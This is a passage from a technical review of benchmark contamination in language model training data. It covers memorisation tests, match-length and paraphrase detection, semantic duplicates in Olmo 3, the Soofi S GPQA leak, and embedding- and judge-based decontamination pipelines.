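The first term is constant, while the second shrinks as the model gets further into the solution. At temperature 1, the probability of reproducing T tokens is e^(−S), where S is the sum of the losses. If E is 0, A is 0.5 and α is 2, S never exceeds 0.82, so the model reproduces a solution of any length at least 44% of the time. If E is 0.02 instead, it adds 8 to S over 400 tokens, and the probability falls to about 0.015%. Even a small constant loss per token therefore makes long verbatim outputs very unlikely.

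### Contaminated models with varied outputs

A model can also learn from copied items without repeating them. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD, a detection method that looks for repetitive outputs. CDD generates one answer at temperature 0 and 50 at temperature 0.8, then counts how many of the 50 are within about five token edits of the temperature 0 answer, comparing at most 100 tokens. A high count suggests that the model has memorised an answer.

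Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on items from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. One variant trained all the parameters. The others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The table gives the accuracy of three detection methods for the largest model on GSM8K, after three passes through the data. Guessing would give 50%.

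| Training method | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All parameters | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's tokens are under the model on average, and Min-k% considers only the least likely tokens. Both detected contamination in most cases where CDD did no better than guessing. Across all three benchmarks, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity.

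Sela chose each method's threshold on the same items used to measure its accuracy, so accuracies slightly above 50% are weak evidence that a method works. Reusing the items can't explain the difference between 50% and 100%. Larger models may behave differently, since CDD worked better in earlier tests on models with seven billion parameters. Still, neither varied outputs nor a short match between a model's output and an item would show that the model never trained on that item.

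### Completing text that researchers removed from the corpus

A model can also reproduce text verbatim that it was not explicitly trained on. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and gave them the first 25 tokens of each training document. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then removed these sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

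When they removed only exact copies of the full 50 tokens, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. In every case they examined, the corpus still contained a near-duplicate. A stricter filter, which removed text that shared any five-token run with the sequences, reduced the share to about 1% but deleted 31% of the corpus. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

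Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the test with exact removal and found that their model completed 74.4% of 1,000 removed sequences. Many of the memorised texts they found were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of n satisfactorily defines whether a text is in the training data. If a 50-token sequence appears there with one token changed in the middle, a 50-token rule counts it as absent, while a five-token rule counts it as present along with a great deal of unrelated text. Match lengths distinguish the near-duplicate from unrelated text, because the near-duplicate has a longest match of about 25 tokens and needs only three phrases, while unrelated text typically matches for about five tokens at a time.

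However, someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat match lengths as well. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 versions of one text, each with some tokens replaced by random ones. If every fourth token is replaced, no version shares more than three consecutive tokens with the original, which is shorter than the average chance match. Yet the models could piece the text together from the versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed a target text verbatim when about half of the tokens in each version were random.

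Randomly changing the case of letters also worked, because it changes how the tokeniser splits the words. A search that lowercases the text before tokenising it would find these copies. Random substitutions are much harder to find, though they are unlikely to occur by accident.

### Measuring match length on outputs

Completion tests usually give a yes-or-no result, but the same match lengths can grade them:

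1. Split the item and give the model the first part.
2. Let it continue at temperature 0 for at least as many tokens as remain in the item.
3. At each position in the rest of the item, find the longest match in the model's continuation.
4. Calculate the longest match, the share of the remainder it covers, and the phrase count.

The climber item can be split into a 19-word prompt, ending with "A climber boils an egg for", and a 19-word remainder, starting with "six minutes". If the model writes "five" instead of "six" and then reproduces the other 18 words, an exact completion test gives the same result as for an unrelated answer, but the longest match is 18 words and the phrase count is 2.

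Suppose the model instead writes "ten minutes and finds that the yolk is still runny. Why?" The longest match is then two words, even though the model has guessed the story. Matches that also occur in the prompt shouldn't count, since the model could have copied them from there.

The formula for the match length expected by chance in a corpus doesn't apply to model outputs, because the model writes its continuation after reading the first half of the item. A capable model will often correctly guess the next few words of a question it has never seen. The right baseline is the match length on new items of the same kind, or on the same item with a similar model that predates the item.

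Temperature 0 is the best starting point because sampling interrupts memorised text. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 95%, it reproduces the whole text at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it reproduces 25 tokens in a row 28% of the time and 100 tokens 0.6% of the time.

A developer could also set the cut-off by experiment. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose inserting some test items into the training data a known number of times, then using them to calibrate measures of memorisation. Ten inserted examples were enough for simple measures based on the model's probabilities. They did not test output match length, but the same procedure would work for it.

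Merrill and colleagues measured the match in the other direction, from generated text to the corpus. Comparing the output with the benchmark item requires no corpus, so researchers can also do this with closed models.

### SWE-bench Verified: a closed corpus

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source Python project. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the fix the project's developers made. Both the problem reports and the fixes are public.

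OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the task and the gold patch, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. All three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or details of the problem description for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The published examples are less conclusive than their match lengths might suggest. For a task in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 reproduced both lines that the developers' fix had added, nine words in total. Three of those words, "username is None", were already in the prompt. The model also put the lines in a different place from where the developers had put them, and they would have a different effect there.

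Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a 13-word comment and a 20-word passage of code, counting anything between spaces as a word. But these lines had been in the public code of Astropy, an astronomy library, before the fix deleted them, so the model could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash identified the problem and reproduced part of the gold patch, matching it for nearly 30 consecutive words. Almost all of these words were existing code around the change, which replaced "$" with "\Z". Recognising the task from its ID is strong evidence that the model was familiar with it, but the ID includes the number of the public pull request on GitHub, so the knowledge needn't have come from the benchmark's own files.

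A match-length score for a code fix should therefore exclude text from the prompt and from the code before the fix. In these examples, that would leave very short matches. Judging each one would require knowing how hard it is to guess and how often the same questions produce such a match for fixes made after the model was trained.

OpenAI used the same method on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and weaker cases, with no model producing a complete gold patch. This supports the claim that SWE-bench Verified is more contaminated. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so it isn't a good replacement.

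Models can also benefit from training data without reproducing it. On another Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct guess that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1. A match-length test could miss this kind of knowledge.

### The zlib ratio

The zlib ratio, a widely used memorisation test that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses an LZ77-type compressor but doesn't search a corpus. It corrects for repetitive text, such as a line of "ha ha ha ha", which a model can easily predict whether or not it has memorised it. The test divides the model's log-perplexity by the size of the text after compression with zlib, which uses DEFLATE. A low ratio means the model predicts the text better than repetition alone would explain.

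Here zlib looks for matches only within the text itself, and a corpus search has to exclude those matches. Benchmark items contain little repetition. The longest repeated string in the climber item is "er boils a", ten characters including spaces. For items this short, the compressed size depends mostly on their length and on which letters they use.

Wei and colleagues tested the ratio on the *Hubble* model with eight billion parameters. The table gives their results for MMLU as AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random inserted item as more suspicious than a random uninserted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

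| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| zlib ratio | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Min-K% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Min-K%++ (a refined version) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Comparison with a clean twin model | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Across MMLU and two other benchmarks, the zlib ratio did slightly worse than loss alone in eight of nine comparisons. None of the methods could reliably detect a single copy. Even comparing the model with a second model trained on the same corpus without the inserted items barely helped. A corpus search would find that single copy, even though it may have had almost no effect on the model.

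The ratio does better at telling whole datasets apart. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compared datasets that 13 models had trained on with datasets published later. The zlib ratio reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.76 for loss and 0.79 for Min-K%. The datasets included code, news and scientific papers, which differ much more in repetitiveness than the questions in one benchmark, so correcting for repetitiveness makes more difference.

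Zawalski and colleagues' method, CoDeC, reached 0.999. It adds another example from the same dataset to the prompt and checks whether the model's confidence falls, as it often does when the model was trained on that dataset. Training on closely related data can also raise the score, so a high CoDeC score doesn't show that the corpus contains a particular item.

### Llamazip: compression by a language model

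*Llamazip* (Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, 2025) replaces the search for earlier text with a language model's predictions. The program uses Llama 3 8B to predict each token of a document. When a prediction is wrong, it stores the number of correct predictions since the last error and the actual token, then continues from the correct text. It compresses the resulting list with gzip.

*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* shrank to 1/40 of its original size and *Frankenstein* to 1/27. Three texts published after Llama 3's release shrank only to about a quarter. With gzip alone, all five shrank to between 35% and 38%, so the novels aren't unusually repetitive.

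Dréano and colleagues also compared the best settings with a less precise version of the model that saw only 16 tokens at a time. With the weaker settings, the compressed file for *Alice* was 12.5 times as large, while the file for a new online novel was 1.2 times as large. They suggest that a large increase in file size indicates memorisation.

The evidence comes from a handful of documents, and the researchers couldn't confirm that Llama 3's corpus contained the two classics. It very probably did, in many copies, which makes the classics the easiest texts to detect. Texts written by language models may cause false alarms. Stories generated by Llama 3 and another model, Mistral, shrank to about 15% of their original size, well below the figure for new human writing.

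Llamazip's list resembles an LZ77 parse, with the model in place of the earlier text. For a benchmark item, one could count the runs of correct predictions in the same way as phrases. If a model had memorised the climber item but predicted "five" where the text has "six", the program would record one error and continue from the correct word. In free generation, the same error could make the rest of the output diverge from the item. The method requires access to the model's next-token predictions given the correct preceding text, which many closed models don't offer.

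## Paraphrase tests: what exact matching misses

A model can learn an item from a document that rewords it, even if the longest match is no longer than chance would produce.

### One item, reworded and translated

The invented item about boiling an egg on a mountain has 38 words:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. A climber boils an egg for six minutes at a high camp and finds the yolk still runny. How should she change the cooking time?

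A light rewording replaces four of them:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a peak than at sea level. A hiker boils an egg for six minutes at a high camp and finds that the yolk is still runny. How should she adjust the cooking time?

A full rewording keeps the problem and little else:

> At altitude, a pot starts to bubble before it gets as hot as it would on the coast. An alpinist takes her egg out after six minutes, and its centre is liquid. Should the next one stay in for more time or less?

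The last version is a German translation:

> Auf einem Berg siedet Wasser bei niedrigerer Temperatur als auf Meereshöhe. Eine Bergsteigerin kocht in einem Hochlager sechs Minuten lang ein Ei, und das Eigelb ist noch flüssig. Wie sollte sie die Kochzeit ändern?

The table again assumes that unrelated documents match four words at every position.

| Version in the corpus | Words shared with the item | Longest match with this version | Longest match in the whole corpus | Phrase count |
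|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 38 | 38 | 38 | 1 |
| Light rewording | 34 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Full rewording | 13 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| German translation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The light rewording keeps 89% of the words, yet the GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 rules would all classify the item as clean. No run reaches 13 words, only 5 of the 31 8-grams survive, and no 50-character string survives. The match length still gives some evidence of copying, since 11 words is well above four. In a real corpus this would be borderline, because new text sometimes shares a run of ten tokens with the corpus by chance.

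The full rewording and the translation have the same match lengths as an item that nobody copied. Searching bytes instead of words doesn't help. After lowercasing, the longest string that the German version shares with the item is "er temperatur", from "lower temperature" and "niedrigerer Temperatur". It has 13 characters, while a typical chance match has about 18.

### Why a few edits do so much damage

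Each replaced word removes only one shared word but also cuts a copied run in two. The table shows both effects for a 38-word item. The average gives equal weight to every choice of positions for the replaced words.

| Words replaced | Share of words in common | Longest run, average | Longest run, if the edits are evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 95% | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 89% | 16 | 7 |
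| 8 | 79% | 10 | 4 |

Eight replacements remove about a fifth of the shared words but shorten the average longest run by nearly three quarters. Real paraphrases are probably closer to the last column, because people mostly replace content words, which are rarely far apart. If someone replaced every content word in the climber item, the longest remaining run would be "How should she".

Counting shared words would be more robust to such edits, but it ignores word order and counts many common English words. Of the 13 words that the full rewording shares with the item, nine are words like "the" and "at", and an unrelated text could easily share as many.

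### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that n-gram matching misses paraphrased and translated test items, as Xin recounts in *What Should We Remove?* (2026). They used a language model to look for such items instead, and found previously unknown overlap in several widely used corpora.

Spiesberger and colleagues extended the search to about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data, made up of all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts equivalent in content to an item but worded differently. The search had three steps:

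1. Compute an embedding for every training text and every benchmark item.
2. For each item and each of five training datasets, take the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings. From these, select either the top 100 or a random 100.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each selected text is a duplicate, and have a stronger model check the ones it accepts.

They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of contest programming.

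Their definition covers more than paraphrases. A training text counts as a duplicate if learning to solve its task is enough to solve the test item, so the training task can be more general than the test item. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a documented function that does the same thing by a different method. The longest run of words the two descriptions share is "nested list", and they share it only if the search treats the underscore in `nested_list` as a space. Nothing suggests that whoever wrote that function had seen MBPP.

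The two prevalence figures are not equally reliable. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, and it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which one task was a subset of the other. They therefore call their figures lower bounds. But wrong acceptances could inflate the figures, because an item counts as contaminated if even one of up to 500 pairs passes. If the two judges together wrongly accepted 0.3% of pairs, and the errors were independent, 78% of items with 500 pairs would have at least one false duplicate.

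For MBPP this hardly matters, since about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. For CodeForces, a safer figure is the 28% of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. An error rate of 5.5% could explain only a small part of that 28%. The search covered just 1% of the pretraining data, so the full corpus probably contains duplicates of many more problems.

### What standard filters remove

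Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rule (50-character strings) | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 rule (13-grams) | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All methods combined, including three others | 10.9 | 0.6 |

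A match-length cut-off of 13 tokens is equivalent to the GPT-3 rule, so it would remove the same 6.1% and 0.1%. A lower cut-off would remove more pairs, but also a lot of unrelated text.

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already cleaned the data, so most of the duplicates with long matches were probably gone before the search began. On raw data, the same filters would remove a larger share. The result still shows that exact matching misses most of the duplicates that remain after filtering.

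### Gains on items without a duplicate

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training examples. They also tested a related benchmark each time, pairing MBPP with HumanEval (both Python tasks), MuSR (reasoning about short stories) with TrueDetective (detective puzzles), and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) with ARC-Challenge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

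| Benchmark | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Regenerated versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
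| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or regenerated versions. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts changed accuracy by less than three points, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gain.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, and versions that also shuffled and substituted parts of the puzzles lowered accuracy to 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many items in the other half were not new to it. The seven-point gain on the other half of MBPP is uncertain because each half has only about 210 items and the standard error is 3.4 points.

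Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more realistic share of duplicates. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item, so they put four regenerated versions of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without the duplicates. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57% after five passes to 51% after ten.

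The dose is realistic for one item but less so for the whole benchmark, because duplicating 125 items at once made MuSR-like problems 5% of the training examples. MBPP tasks are also short and common, so a rate estimated from them is likely to be too high for more unusual benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

These gains affect any study that compares accuracy on items with and without long matches. If training on duplicates of some items raises accuracy on all items, both groups improve, and the difference between them reflects little or none of the gain. On MuSR, that comparison would have given an effect of 0.6 points for exact copies instead of about 21.

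### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion parameters, together with much of its training data. People examining the data soon found reworded questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, including questions from its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. They appeared in English and in machine-translated German.

The developers confirmed the finding and explained it in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They traced the questions to QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions. Its makers published the whole test as a single file set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the developers' program selected data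 by that label. The same error affected three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

The problem was not apparent from the scores. During the late training phase that included QA-base, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. In the same phase, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so the 11-point gain on GPQA didn't stand out. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

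It is unknown how much of the 11 points came from the leaked questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at launch that Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, which suggests that the leak had a large effect. But Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, where nobody has reported a leak, so the training data may differ in other useful ways.

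The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models, and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved files instead of relying on labels, and screens the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with its benchmarks. The approved list addresses the cause, but the n-gram screen might well have missed these questions because they were reworded or in German.

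Nicolas Flores-Herr, who works on the project, argued that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in published data. This is a fair point, since the people who found it did so by looking at the dataset itself.

### Machine translation at scale

Developers now translate training data in bulk, which can turn one English copy of a benchmark item into dozens of translations that a search for the English text can't find. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, made by translating about 155 million English web pages. The training data for Soofi S includes some of this corpus.

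They considered the risk of contamination low, so they did not decontaminate the released corpus. They also trained models with and without n-gram decontamination of the English source, and concluded that contamination did not explain the benefits of their data. That check covers only what n-grams can find in the English text. It is also weak evidence about much larger models, which memorise more than the two-billion-parameter models they trained.

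Developers can check a translated corpus by searching its English source pages for benchmark items, since exact matching works there, and deleting every translation of a page that matches. Idahl and colleagues recorded which source page each translation came from, so this can be done for their corpus. It is much easier than searching the translations for benchmark items, which n-gram scans such as the one in *K2-Horizon* miss once they are translated. It doesn't catch items that were already reworded on the English page.

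### Searches that tolerate different words

*SoftMatcha 2* describes a search that still works through the text in order but accepts similar words. It represents each word as a vector and compares words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical words. For a string of words with cosines c₁, c₂ and so on, the similarity is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

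The result is close to the lowest cosine in the string and falls with each additional difference. Extra or missing words also lower it, but words that carry little information, such as "the", lower it less. By contrast, the mismatch budget in LONGEST-MATCH does not depend on what the words mean.

Trying every combination of similar words would take far too long, so the program extends the query one word at a time and drops any candidate string that doesn't occur in the corpus. With this and two related shortcuts, the number of lookups grows 2.3-fold per word instead of 5.2-fold. Over ten words, that reduces the number of lookups by a factor of about 3,000.

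For the contamination test, the researchers compared every 10-token string in an item with strings in the corpus, and counted a similarity of at least 0.6 as a match. They labelled an item dirty if 80% of its strings had a match. If each replacement word has a cosine of 0.7 with the original word, a string with two replacements scores 0.63 and still matches, while one with three scores 0.59 and doesn't. In the light rewording of the climber item, no ten consecutive words contain more than two replacements, so the search would find it, but it would miss the full rewording.

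The researchers used seven benchmarks and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The tolerant search added 36 items to the 338 exact matches. They checked all 36 by hand and classified 18 as the same question with small differences, 11 as the same template with different numbers, and 7 as false alarms.

Some of the 18 differed from the benchmark only by an inserted comma, so an exact search that strips punctuation would have found them too. In another case, the corpus version of a 15-word MMLU question about electric circuits is missing one "in", which cuts the longest match to 11 words at most.

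The templates are harder to detect by exact matching. One item from the MATH benchmark begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11". The corpus has the same problem with the numbers 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The two versions share 80% of their words, but the longest match is "The sum of two numbers is", six words out of 20.

An increase from 338 to 374 items looks small given that Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for every MBPP item. The results are compatible because SoftMatcha 2 finds only texts that follow the item nearly word for word. It can't match "U.S." with "United States", for example.

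Once the index was built, 95% of the tool's searches on the full corpus finished within 0.28 seconds. The index for the 6.7 TB corpus takes up 21.6 TB, including the text. Building it took 54 hours on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about 1,000 processor-hours per terabyte of corpus.

### Embeddings and a model as judge

Embeddings can find looser paraphrases and, with a multilingual model, translations, but embedding a whole corpus takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed their 260 GB, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours per terabyte. At that rate, the 17 TB of DCLM-baseline would take about 25,000 GPU-hours. A scan for exact matches should need a few hundred hours per terabyte on ordinary processors, which are far cheaper.

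Embeddings alone also flag too many pairs. Xin compared several removal policies on six benchmarks and 16 open datasets of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which contain 1.67 million problems in total. Two reviewers judged samples of the flagged pairs without knowing which policy flagged them. The table gives results for datasets and benchmark questions that Xin set aside for the final test. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the policy flagged.

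| Policy | Problems removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole problem | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or large n-gram overlap | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Language model as judge in doubtful cases | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

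A match-length score would probably do about as well as the method in the second row, since both measure the same kind of overlap. That row's 70% precision is unstable, as it was 18% in the larger sample Xin set aside for choosing thresholds.

Xin also reviewed every candidate match for 59 of the problems that the policy would remove at the 0.80 threshold. For 52 of them, none of the matches was a real copy. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and none of the five thresholds reached both 90% precision and 90% recall.

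The judge did far better, but its 98% recall needs some caution. Xin could count only cases that the exact, n-gram or embedding search had already proposed, so the figure leaves out any paraphrase that all three missed. The problems were also all English-language mathematics questions, which a judge can compare fairly easily.

Developers have begun to use this combination. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects candidates with two similarity measures and then has a language model check each one. The team compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, that matched 1,808 benchmark questions. That is about 11 samples per question, so removing only the closest match to each question would have left most of the matching samples in the data.

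Post-training data is the natural place to start testing for paraphrases because it is much smaller than the pretraining corpus and often contains synthetic problems that developers derived from existing ones. Embeddings are the main obstacle to testing a full pretraining corpus. A developer could run the exact search on all the data and use embeddings and a judge only on the datasets most likely to contain reworded questions.

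### Contamination or legitimate practice?

Everyone in this literature counts a reworded test question as contamination, but they disagree about problems that only resemble one. *SoftMatcha 2* counts the problem with 139 and 19 as contaminated, while Xin would label it a "changed instance" and keep it in the training data. Under *SoftMatcha 2*'s broader definition, some of the 52 false removals would have been correct, so Xin's low precision for embeddings depends partly on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues use a still broader definition, which includes independently written texts that teach the same method.

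The best argument for the broad definition is that people use scores to judge general ability. A reader who sees a high score on MuSR infers that the model can reason about stories in general. If training on near-equivalents adds 10 points on MuSR and nothing on a similar test, that inference is wrong, regardless of who wrote the near-equivalents or how they are worded. Developers also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, as the Nemotron team points out, so inflated scores can lead them to release a worse one.

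But people learn mathematics and programming by solving similar problems. Flattening a nested list is a standard exercise, and a model trained without any text that teaches it would be a worse programmer. Droste and colleagues defend the intended content of QA-base, paraphrased training questions from standard benchmarks, by pointing to similar data in Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a related objection to their own work, that developers may simply want to cover all common tasks in training, and that a model that does those tasks well is useful even if it generalises poorly. They answer that developers should then say so, and that covering many tasks may still not be equivalent to handling new ones.

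Much of the disagreement is about whether the gains carry over to other tests, and there is little evidence on that. Scores on the benchmark related to MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it when guessing would give about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show any improvement. The benchmark related to ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The closest pair was MBPP and HumanEval, where semantic duplicates raised the related score by 12 points and exact copies did not raise it. That looks more like learning to program than memorising a test, but the standard errors are nearly four points on each score, so the result needs repeating.

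The answer may therefore differ between benchmarks. Practice on similar tasks seems to build the skill that a basic Python test is meant to measure, but it undermines a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems by making the problems familiar. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If both scores rise after training on similar problems, the model has probably learned something general.
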